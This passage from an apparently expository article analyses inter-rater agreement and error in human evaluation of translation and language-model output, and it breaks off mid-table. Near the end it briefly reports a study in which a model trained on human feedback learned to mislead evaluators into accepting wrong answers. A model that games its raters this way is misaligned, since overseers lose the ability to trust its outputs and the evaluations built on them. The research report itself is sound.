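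When Almaghout and colleagues counted any overlap between two marked spans as a match, average agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 on the English–German and Chinese–English ratings from WMT's 2023 data. Raters also seldom agreed on which passages had no faults (0.18 for the 70 pairs), perhaps because one doubtful comma in several paragraphs can change a rater's answer.

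Much of this disagreement could be a matter of taste. Agreement on "awkward" style was only 0.13. But agreement was also low for some faults that leave little room for taste, at 0.21 for untranslated text and 0.25 for wrongly formatted dates. It is normally clear whether a phrase has been translated, so if only one rater marks it as untranslated, one of the two has probably made a mistake. However, the other rater may have marked the same phrase under a different heading, so even these figures can't be converted into error rates.

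For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the two sets of human scores agreed no better than chance. Scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, matched one set much more closely than the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round of rating in each language went wrong. The model's scores are a good reason to investigate but not proof, because the model could miss the same errors as one set of raters.

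Raters did agree when a fault was obvious. In WMT's 2025 data, about 60 per cent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. Raters were instructed to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of 0 and did so consistently, with alpha above 0.90. Professionals apparently make few mistakes when a rule is clear and easy to apply at a glance.

Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) report much lower figures in an appendix to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*. They correlated the scores of pairs of MQM raters on WMT's 2022 Chinese–English data. For the six pairs with at least 280 segments in common, the correlations ranged from −0.005 to 0.287. A pair with 1,049 common segments had a correlation of only 0.036.

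The low correlations between paired raters are weak evidence of error until somebody checks whether both raters in each pair scored the same translations. The appendix says only that they rated the same segments, which could mean the same Chinese sentences translated by different systems. In that case, a low correlation would be unsurprising, because one translation may be good and the other bad. If the raters did score the same translations, their ratings of individual segments would be close to useless.

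### Professionals judging professional work

Experts also disagree often when they compare whole pieces of work with plenty of time, so having to mark small faults quickly may not be the only reason translators disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which, and took over an hour on average for each comparison.

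Two experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, with half credit when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would score 50 per cent.

Patwardhan and colleagues also gave other experts the cases in which GPT-5, one of the models, had lost to the human professional. In 23 per cent of the new ratings, the expert preferred the model's work. This figure measures how often the second expert reversed the first rating, not how often the first rating was wrong, because the second expert may have been wrong instead. The experts considered style and layout as well as correctness, and two competent lawyers can prefer different memos without either making a mistake.

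HealthBench is a large test in which physicians decide whether a medical chatbot's answer meets a stated criterion, such as one about referring a patient to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which were rated by exactly two physicians.

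If every criterion had a right answer, and physicians erred independently at the same rate e, two physicians would disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the cases. A disagreement rate of 22.5 per cent would then mean that each physician was wrong about 13 per cent of the time. It is doubtful that every criterion has a right answer, though, because three language models classified about 70 per cent of the criteria as normative, meaning that they concern what a good answer ought to do.

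Differences in how strictly physicians judged accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their decisions. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The quality of the question mattered more. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by whether they left something uncertain. The raters split on 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. If a user doesn't mention the patient's age, one physician may picture a child and another an adult without either making a mistake.

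The raters disagreed on 13.4 per cent of cases where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty. This similarity counts against the view that expert disagreement mostly reflects legitimate differences of opinion, because such differences should be most common where the medical evidence is unclear. The disagreements on cases with no uncertainty are the most likely to include oversights. If a physician's error caused every one of them, the same formula would give an error rate of about 7 per cent per physician.

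That rate is an inference too, since no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas call for having physicians regrade cases, and cite a study of breast biopsies that tested pathologists this way. When the pathologists looked again at slides they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline condition, they repeated their diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

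## What agreement scores reveal about rating error, and what they miss

When two raters answer differently and the question has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum on error. If two raters agree on a share A of the items, their average error rate is at least

(1 − A) / 2

The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, so if every case had a right answer, at least 11 per cent of their decisions were wrong.

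No maximum follows, because two raters can be wrong together. With only two possible labels, such as "major fault" and "no major fault", the exact relation is

average error rate = (1 − A) / 2 + share of items on which both raters are wrong

Agreement scores give no information about errors that raters share. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the example of two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two labels and so agree perfectly. Passonneau and Carpenter think researchers trust agreement because there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so matching answers are probably right. That reasoning is weakest with two labels, where there is only one way to be wrong.

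Estimating the error rate itself, and not just its minimum, takes an assumption about how often raters err together. The simplest is that each rater errs at the same rate e, equally often on both labels and independently of the other rater. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

and therefore e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2, provided that raters are right more often than not.

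| Agreement | Minimum average error rate | Error rate if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 10% | 11.3% |
| 70% | 15% | 18.4% |
| 60% | 20% | 27.6% |

If two raters make errors independently and agree on 80 per cent of items, they would both be wrong on only 1.3 per cent, so nearly all the labels they agreed on would be right.

### Correcting for chance

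Raw agreement can be high even if nobody reads the items. Suppose 95 per cent of segments have no major fault, and two raters label them at random, each choosing "no major fault" 95 per cent of the time. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, of the segments.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If C is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

To find C, researchers multiply the two raters' shares of each label and add up the products. The random raters above get a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

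α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is what would result from pooling all the raters' labels and reassigning them at random. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count some disagreements as larger than others.

Kappa and alpha usually give similar values for two raters and unordered labels. When one rater marks more faults than the other, however, alpha counts all of the resulting disagreement, while kappa includes some of it in the chance term. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) therefore recommend alpha for judging whether other raters would produce the same ratings, and consider kappa more useful for deciding whether to trust the labels that two particular raters agree on. They compare the raters to an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who seldom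 agree but are more convincing when they do.

Both scores depend heavily on how common each label is. The table below is still based on independent and symmetric errors. Agreement in the middle column is 80 per cent in every row because the error rate is the same.

| Items that truly carry the common label | Kappa when each rater errs on 11.3% of items | Error rate at which kappa reaches 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
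| 50% | 0.60 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 0.49 | 3.6% |
| 90% | 0.35 | 2.1% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 1.1% |

In the last row, each rater uses the common label on 84.9 per cent of items. Chance agreement is 0.849² + 0.151² = 0.743, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.743) / (1 − 0.743) = 0.22.

Artstein and Poesio argue that such a low score is justified. When one label is rare, kappa mainly measures whether raters agree on when to use it. Out of 1,000 segments, 50 have a major fault. Each rater finds about 44 of these but also wrongly marks 107 others. As a result, each rater gives the "major fault" label to only 34 per cent of the segments that the other rater gave it to.

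Passonneau and Carpenter argue that accurate annotators can have low agreement scores when one label dominates. In their example, two annotators are each 90 per cent accurate on data where 95 per cent of items carry one label, and their chance-corrected agreement is −0.053. That calculation assumes that annotators who are 90 per cent accurate also agree on 90 per cent of items. If their errors were independent and equally likely on either label, they would agree on 82 per cent of items and have a kappa of about 0.25, which is still low. But someone who gave every item the common label would be 95 per cent accurate, so these annotators are not very good, and their low kappa is less surprising than it seems.

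According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays higher when labels are unbalanced. In the last row of the table, AC1 would be 0.73 instead of 0.22. However, the two raters who labelled at random would score about 0.90, so a high AC1 does not show that raters can tell faulty text from good text.

Real raters also tend to miss more faults than they invent. Suppose a tenth of segments have a major fault, and each rater misses 30 per cent of these and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the others. Two such raters will agree on 94 per cent of segments, with a kappa of 0.59, even though each has missed nearly a third of the major faults.

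### Telling three raters apart

Agreement between two raters can't show which of them is more accurate. With three raters this becomes possible, again assuming two labels and independent, symmetric errors.

Score each rater +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. A rater with error rate e averages 1 − 2e. If two raters agree, the product of their scores is +1, and if they disagree it is −1, so the product averages A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1. The average product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages, so for raters 1 and 2

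2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. Say raters 1 and 2 agree on 82 per cent of items, raters 1 and 3 on 74 per cent, and raters 2 and 3 on 70 per cent. The left-hand sides are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.40. Multiplying the two equations that include rater 1 and dividing by the remaining one gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.40 = 0.768

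Rater 1 is therefore wrong on about 6 per cent of items. Putting this value back into the equations gives 13 per cent for rater 2 and 23 per cent for rater 3. The same agreement figures would arise if the raters were wrong on 94, 87 and 77 per cent of items, so the method also depends on assuming that they are mostly right.

Statistical models such as Dawid and Skene's extend this idea by estimating separate error rates for each label. *How to Get the Most out of Your Curation Effort* (Rzhetsky, Shatkay and Wilbur, 2009) used models of disagreement between experts to estimate the probability that each annotation is correct.

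These estimates fail if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the items contain a fluent mistranslation that fools all three raters, but they rate the rest as before.

| | Estimated error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6% | 16% |
| Rater 2 | 12% | 22% |
| Rater 3 | 20% | 30% |

All three raters have become much less accurate, but their pairwise agreement has risen to 84, 77 and 73 per cent, so the method's estimates show a slight improvement in accuracy. Adding a fourth rater would give six agreement figures from which to estimate four unknown error rates, and inconsistencies among those figures could show that the raters' mistakes are not independent. But if the raters are equally accurate, all six figures will be the same whether or not the raters share a blind spot.

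### Hard items

Raters can be wrong on the same items without sharing a bias, because some items are harder than others. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) work out what agreement implies if raters always agree on easy items and decide hard ones by coin flip.

If two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items, and the two possible labels are equally common, kappa is 0.80. Assuming the raters always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones, all 100 disagreements are on hard items. Two random guesses match half the time, so the raters probably agreed by chance on about 100 more hard items, or 11 per cent of the agreed items. Allowing for random variation in the guesses, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put this share at no more than 13.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

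They consider such items unsuitable for testing because current theory can't determine the right label. If the items do have right labels, about half of the matching coin flips will be correct. The same 90 per cent agreement then has very different implications depending on where the errors occur:

| | Each rater's error rate | Wrong labels among the agreed items |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly over all items | 5.3% | 0.3% |
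| Errors only on hard items | 10% | 5.6% |

Removing the items raters disagree on would therefore leave almost no wrong labels in the first case, but about one label in 18 would still be wrong in the second.

Adding raters makes unanimous labels more reliable, because several raters who are guessing on a hard item seldom all choose the same label. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider five raters who agree unanimously on 660 of 1,000 items. Their kappa would be about 0.64, which many researchers would reject, but no more than 5 per cent of the unanimous items would be hard. Two raters would need a kappa of 0.93 to meet the same standard.

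Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that the model is deliberately simple and suggest extending it to include random errors on easy items. The model also assumes that raters guess independently. If a hard sentence leads all five raters to the same wrong answer, the model will probably count it as easy.

### Where the 0.8 threshold came from

Many researchers treat an agreement score of 0.8 as good and a score between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the rule to a 1980 remark by Klaus Krippendorff about content analysis, in which researchers classify texts to study them. He observed that correlations between two variables tended not to be statistically significant when the reliability of the classifications was below 0.8. Carletta brought the rule to computational linguistics in 1996. Artstein and Poesio report that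 Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

On another common scale, by Landis and Koch, any score from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". That includes 0.65, which is too low for even tentative conclusions on the previous scale. Researchers often don't say which scale they use. Of the 24 text-generation papers in Amidei and colleagues' 2019 review that reported agreement, five referred to a scale for interpreting it, and nine used an agreement measure that did not suit their data.

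Sampling error also makes a sharp threshold hard to defend. If two raters agree on 90 of 100 items and the labels are balanced, kappa is 0.80, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. Passonneau and Carpenter note that researchers rarely publish such intervals.

Passonneau and Carpenter also tested whether good labels can be obtained when agreement is low. They used a collection with about 1,000 sentences for each of many English words, in which trained undergraduates had chosen the word's dictionary sense in each sentence. For 45 of the words, they collected 20 to 25 new labels per sentence from Mechanical Turk workers and used Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the correct sense. The undergraduates' alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of the 45 words. But for 42 of the 45, the model assigned a probability above 99 per cent to at least 80 per cent of its labels.

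That certainty would be misplaced if most workers confused the same two senses. The undergraduates' agreement on a word, measured by alpha, did not predict how often their labels matched the model's. If the model's labels are mostly correct, words with high agreement did not have noticeably more accurate labels.

Some of the mismatches probably came from the dictionary. When workers most often chose the sense of "meet" about satisfying a condition, the undergraduates chose the one about filling a want or need 19 per cent of the time. The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense the workers had preferred.

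### Random and patterned disagreement

A single agreement score doesn't show whether raters make scattered mistakes or repeat the same one. Reidsma and Carletta simulated how this difference affects programs that learn from human labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five true labels that were about equally common. They then changed some of the labels to imitate a rater's mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. By varying the number of mistakes, they produced kappa scores for agreement from 0 to 1.

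When the simulated rater's mistakes were random, they had little effect on what the network learned. The network was more accurate than it appeared, because some of its supposed errors were correct answers to items the rater had mislabelled. This held even at very low kappas.

In another version, the rater overused the least common label. The network learned to overuse it too, so its measured accuracy was too high when the test labels had the same bias. If the true relation between the items' features and their labels was very strong, this inflation happened only at kappas below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relation, it happened at kappas that researchers commonly accept, and with a weak one it could happen above 0.8.

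Automatic metrics trained on human ratings may have the same problem if raters share a habit, such as overlooking mistranslations in fluent sentences. Random rating errors would instead make a metric look somewhat worse than it is.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by examining only the items on which raters disagree. If the disagreements are random, one rater's label should not help to predict the other's. This test needs more than two possible labels, because with only two, raters who disagree must have chosen opposite ones. For two-label ratings, researchers can instead count how often each rater marked a fault when the other didn't. If rater 1 did so in 90 of 100 disagreements, either rater 1 marks too many faults or rater 2 misses some. Neither method will find habits that both raters share, because these produce no disagreement.

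Artstein and Poesio accept the simulation's results but defend measuring agreement. They argue that its purpose is to check whether the labels capture something real, and that a program can learn labels that don't. They treat acceptable agreement as a minimum requirement. They also warn that experts who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know what the research is for, rather than because the guidelines are clear. Discussion between raters, as in SummEval's second round, causes a similar problem.

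### Correlation and severity

Agreement scores can show differences between raters that correlation misses. Suppose one rater gives three translations 80, 60 and 40 points, and a stricter rater gives them 60, 40 and 20. The correlation is 1, although the raters never give the same translation the same score. Alpha, calculated from squared differences, is 0.55.

Correlation therefore gives no warning when raters score different systems and the 20-point gap could decide the winner.

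A high correlation also doesn't rule out missed faults. If three translations contain 10, 6 and 2 faults and a rater finds half of the faults in each, the rater's counts correlate perfectly with the true ones. In a real evaluation the proportion found would vary, but a rater can miss many faults and still put translations in nearly the right order.

### Agreement on words, texts and systems

The same ratings can show high or low agreement depending on what researchers compare. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had three people mark faults in 240 texts that four systems had written from data such as weather forecasts and phone specifications. The researchers calculated alpha for which words the raters marked, the number of faults per text, and the average number of faults per system.

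| Type of fault | Words | Texts | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable against the data | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Song and colleagues give two reasons for the low agreement on words: whether something is misleading is subjective, and raters choose different boundaries, such as "5000 mAh" or "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Subjectivity explains little, because alpha for incorrect facts alone is also 0.37. Boundaries surely matter, but they should affect the number of faults per text much less, and alpha for the number of incorrect facts is still only 0.55. Some raters probably missed factual mistakes that others noticed.

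Agreement on systems can be much higher because random errors cancel out in averages. The intraclass correlation, another agreement score, makes this easy to calculate. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Suppose that on a 100-point scale, outputs by the same system vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 5, agreement on single outputs is

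(5² + 10²) / (5² + 10² + 20²) = 0.24

When two raters each score the same 100 outputs per system, the variances from outputs and random error shrink by a factor of 100, and agreement on the systems' averages is

(25 + 1) / (25 + 1 + 4) = 0.87

The table compares this with two variations.

| | Agreement on single outputs | Agreement on averages of 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Systems differ clearly (standard deviation 5) | 0.24 | 0.87 |
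| Systems are close (standard deviation 1) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Systems differ clearly, and each rater has personal likes and dislikes among them (standard deviation 3) | 0.23 | 0.67 |

In the second row, raters make the same errors as in the first, but agreement on systems drops from 0.87 to 0.33 because the real differences between systems are smaller. A high score may therefore mean only that some systems were much worse than others. In Song and colleagues' data, raters found an average of about 2.6 and 2.0 faults per text for the two weaker systems, and 0.79 and 0.77 for the two stronger ones. Most of the variation is between these two pairs, so the alpha of 0.90 is little evidence that raters agreed on which of the two stronger systems was better.

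The last row shows that agreement on systems can reveal bias if raters favour different systems. If they favour the same system, the bias counts as a real difference between systems and raises agreement.

Researchers should report agreement for the scores they intend to use. When they test a metric on single outputs, high agreement on systems does not show that the ratings of those outputs are reliable. James explains that the intraclass correlation has separate versions for one rater's scores and for the average of several raters' scores. A team that publishes the average of three raters' scores but reports agreement between single raters will understate the reliability of its data.

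### Scores for marked faults

Kappa requires a fixed list of items to label, but raters who mark faults decide where each fault begins and ends. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) allowed marked passages to overlap and told raters to select the smallest stretch of text that contained the problem. Even with that rule, one rater may mark "sober stomach" and another "on a sober stomach".

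The usual score is F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks both raters made. If one rater marks six faults, another marks four, and three of them match, F1 is 6/10, or 0.6. James describes the common practice of counting only exact matches, under which the two "stomach" marks would score 0. Counting matching words instead gives 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers say which matching rule they used.

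F1 does not correct for chance agreement, but this matters little when marks are rare. Kappa for marked words is then close to F1, because nearly all the agreement expected by chance is on unmarked words. F1 is undefined for a segment in which neither rater marks anything. Counting such segments as perfect agreement raises the average for good translations, even if both raters missed an error.

F1 can be turned into a miss rate. If each rater independently finds a share r of the real faults, and a share f of each rater's marks are false and match nothing, then

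F1 = r × (1 − f)

The English–German translators who reviewed their own marks for Riley and colleagues had apparently found about 69 per cent of the faults in their first pass, with about 10 per cent of their marks false. Two raters with those error rates would agree with an F1 of about 0.62, but the measured overlap between raters was only 0.32 to 0.35. The measured figure depends on how much of the marked text overlaps, so part of the gap comes from raters marking different boundaries for the same fault. The rest must come from differences of judgement or from faults that translators missed both times.

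A more elaborate score called gamma, unrelated to Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, finds the best pairing between two raters' marks and corrects for chance. It gives partial credit for marks that differ slightly in position or category. Severity labels are ordered from "none" to "minor" to "major", so alpha or weighted kappa can count a disagreement between "none" and "major" as larger than one between "minor" and "major".

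### Scores for preferences with ties

Weighted scores also suit preferences, because two raters who prefer opposite systems disagree more than if one of them had called a tie. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which one of three labels lies halfway between the other two. The same weights fit preferences: 0 for the same answer, 0.5 for a tie against a win, and 1 for opposite winners. Weighted kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance.

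Here are two invented pairs of raters who each judge 100 items:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 70 | 70 |
| One calls a tie, the other picks a winner | 26 | 4 |
| Opposite winners | 4 | 26 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The kappas are based on the assumption that each rater in the first pair chose A 44 times, B 33 times and a tie 23 times, and that each rater in the second pair chose A 49 times, B 39 times and a tie 12 times. In the second pair, one rater often chose A where the other chose B, but ordinary kappa makes the two pairs look almost equally reliable.

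The weight of 0.5 is a choice, but it matches the effect on the result, since changing a win for A to a tie reduces A's lead by one item and changing it to a win for B reduces the lead by two. The weight makes less sense if raters use "tie" to mean that they can't tell which output is better, because a more careful reading might have revealed a real preference in some of those cases.

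## How rater error changes a comparison of two systems

Raters can make many mistakes and still pick the better system, provided the mistakes affect both systems equally. In the invented examples below, system B is truly better than system A.

### Random error on scores

Rating errors that average zero make the gap between two systems' scores less certain but don't change the expected gap. Errors can't average zero at the end of a scale, though, because a flawless translation can get a score that is too low but not one that is too high. Raters who mark faults also tend to miss more than they invent. Even so, the winner stays the same if raters miss the same share of faults in both systems' output. If system A's translations contain 10 faults per 100 sentences and system B's contain 8, raters who find 75 per cent of the faults in each will count 7.5 and 6. B still wins, but its lead shrinks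 from 2 faults to 1.5, and both systems look better than they are.

### Random error on preferences

Random error shrinks the lead when raters give preferences, too. Suppose there are no ties and raters pick the wrong output on a share e of the items, regardless of which system wrote the better one. B then gets a vote when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

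observed win rate = (1 − e) × true win rate + e × (1 − true win rate)

which simplifies to

observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

If B is better on 60 per cent of items and the error rate e is 0.15, B's observed win rate is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 57 per cent. Its lead over A falls from 20 percentage points to 14. An error rate of 15 per cent is not extreme, because two raters who each err that often, independently, would agree on about 75 per cent of items, more than the GDPval experts did.

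The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the lead. Random error multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, so it multiplies the number needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)². The table shows this effect for a true win rate of 60 per cent. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

| Error rate | Observed win rate | Lead (points) | 1/(1 − 2e)² | Comparisons needed |
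|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20 | 1 | 190 |
| 5% | 59% | 18 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 15% | 57% | 14 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 25% | 55% | 10 | 4.0 | 780 |
| 35% | 53% | 6 | 11.1 | 2,200 |
| 45% | 51% | 2 | 100 | 19,600 |

System B remains the expected winner as long as the rater error rate, e, is below one half. But 200 comparisons, which would be enough with perfect raters, are too few if raters are wrong 15 per cent of the time.

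Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a more general version for people who check whether a model's answers are correct. Their checkers accept a share s of the correct answers and a share α of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. If θ is the share of answers that are truly correct, the share that people accept is

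sθ + α(1 − θ)

Correcting for known error rates multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly 1/(s − α)². When both kinds of mistake occur at the same rate e, s − α equals 1 − 2e, so the penalty is the same as in the table.

### When the wrong system wins

Unequal error rates can do more than shrink a lead. In both rows of the table below, B is again better on 60 per cent of items, and raters are wrong on 22 per cent of all items.

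| | Raters wrong when A is better | Raters wrong when B is better | B's observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Unequal errors | 10% | 30% | 46% |

In the bottom row, A appears to win. This can happen even if raters don't deliberately favour A. A's better outputs may be better because they read more smoothly, and B's because they keep the meaning. A rater can see smooth wording at a glance but has to check the original to notice a missing "not", so a hurried rater will recognise A's wins more often than B's.

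The same reversal can happen with marked faults if raters overlook more of them in A's fluent text:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per 100 sentences | 10 | 8 |
| Share that raters find | 60% | 90% |
| Faults counted per 100 sentences | 6.0 | 7.2 |

B has fewer faults than A but a worse score. B has 80 per cent as many faults as A, so the ranking reverses whenever the share of A's faults that raters find is less than 80 per cent of the share they find of B's. If raters find 90 per cent of B's faults, they must find at least 72 per cent of A's to avoid a reversal.

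The closer two systems' scores are, the smaller the difference in the share of faults raters find that can reverse their order. The two best English–German machine systems in Freitag and colleagues' data averaged 2.02 and 2.25 fault points. Suppose the raters found 69 per cent of the runner-up's points, which is roughly what the re-annotation study implies for professionals on that language pair. The published order would then be wrong if they found less than 62 per cent of the winner's. Nobody knows whether they did, but a difference of seven percentage points seems plausible.

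Scores can correlate well with the truth and still contain this kind of error. In the data von Däniken and colleagues used to test XCOMET, the metric's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with expert ratings of single segments, very high for a metric. Yet it overrated the weakest system by 2.0 points on the experts' scale and underrated the strongest by 0.8.

### Why a significance test gives no warning

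A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one if both systems had the same expected rating. In the fault example, the expected ratings differ (6.0 and 7.2), so a significant result is correct about the ratings. It doesn't show whether the gap comes from the translations or from the raters. The data would look the same if A had 6 faults per 100 sentences, B had 7.2, and raters found all of them.

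Collecting more data makes the wrong result more convincing. The next table assumes that faults occur independently and that raters still find 60 per cent of A's faults and 90 per cent of B's.

| Sentences rated per system | Chance that A appears better | Chance that A appears significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 18% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

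With 10,000 sentences, a typical 95 per cent confidence interval would show B with between 0.5 and 1.9 more faults per 100 sentences than A, when B actually has 2 fewer. Hiring more raters with the same detection rates wouldn't help, because the average counts would still be 6.0 for A and 7.2 for B.

Choi and colleagues similarly conclude that if each output has only one human label of unknown reliability, the data generally can't determine the true share of correct answers, no matter how many outputs people check. Researchers need repeated or adjudicated labels, or further assumptions.

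Deriu and colleagues found that automatic metrics, when not corrected for error, showed a significant difference where human ratings showed none for an average of 23 to 33 per cent of all system pairs. Some of those differences may be real, since the metrics rated many more outputs than people did. But the larger sample alone can't explain why the metrics and the human ratings also gave opposite winners for some pairs.

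### Ties

If raters can also call a tie, one error rate is not enough to describe them. Deriu and colleagues use a confusion matrix for metrics, with human ratings as its columns. The same matrix works for a human rater if the columns are the correct answers, which are unknown. The table describes two invented raters who differ only in how they treat outputs of equal quality.

| Rater's answer | A truly better | Truly equal (impartial rater) | Truly equal (rater who likes A's style) | B truly better |
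|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tie | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| B is better | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Suppose that out of 100 items, B is truly better on 40, A is truly better on 30, and the other 30 are equal. B's true lead is 10 items. To find the observed lead, subtract the chance of an "A is better" answer from the chance of a "B is better" answer in each column, then multiply by the number of items:

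impartial rater: 0.65 × 40 − 0.65 × 30 + 0 × 30 = 6.5

rater who likes A's style: 0.65 × 40 − 0.65 × 30 − 0.30 × 30 = −2.5

The impartial rater understates B's lead, while the other rater puts A ahead. Both recognise real differences equally well, so a bias that affects only tied items is enough to reverse the result.

Rater error doesn't change which system is expected to win if raters recognise A's wins and B's wins equally well, split their mistakes on ties evenly between the two systems, and don't pick the worse output more often than the better one. If raters treat the systems unequally, whether the expected winner changes depends on the size of the true lead and the number of ties.

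Ties are common when systems are close. Von Däniken and colleagues compared two systems from WMT's 2022 English–German contest, Online-W and JDExploreAcademy. Expert raters scored Online-W higher on 24.1 per cent of segments, lower on 18.6 per cent and equally on 57.3 per cent. If those were the true shares, Online-W's lead would be 5.5 points. Even if raters judged the unequal segments perfectly, they would erase that lead by favouring JDExploreAcademy over Online-W by 10 percentage points on the equal ones.

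Von Däniken and colleagues prove a related result for their favouritism score, which counts an error that swaps the winner twice as heavily as one that involves a tie. If the errors in each direction balance out under this weighting, the winner can't change. Balance is a stricter condition than equal treatment. The impartial rater above treats both systems alike but reduces B's lead from 10 to 6.5, so the score would show slight favouritism toward A, the weaker system.

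### Assertive, long and well-formatted answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that such errors occur with real text. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Non-expert crowd workers from Prolific checked the outputs for factual errors and were told to use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which a model refused the request.

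| Tone of the output | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers rated the assertive outputs as the most accurate, whereas the researchers rated them as the least accurate. The crowd marked a little over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Each output's result was the majority answer of four workers, but majority voting does little to catch an error that most raters miss. If each of three raters has a 40 per cent chance of noticing an error, a majority will notice it only 35 per cent of the time.

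Hosking and colleagues' percentages appear to come from only 50 to 60 outputs for each tone, so the rise from 12.5 to 24.6 per cent could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But even if the true error rate was the same for every tone, the crowd workers would still have found fewer errors in the assertive outputs, and a comparison between a cautious model and an assertive one would have unfairly favoured the assertive one.

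Output length may explain some of the difference in true error rates. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. If a model's longer outputs also sound confident, raters may find a smaller share of their errors.

Raters with relevant experience can make similar mistakes when time is short. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people experienced in reading or programming accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained using human feedback, although its accuracy had barely improved.

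Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared crowd workers with 20 raters they describe as experts. These 20 had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and were chosen for their command of English, not their knowledge of the subjects. The language model GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, some with deliberate mistakes, and the researchers edited the answers where necessary. Raters compared pairs of answers, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the time.

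| Answer | Length | Crowd workers | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|---|
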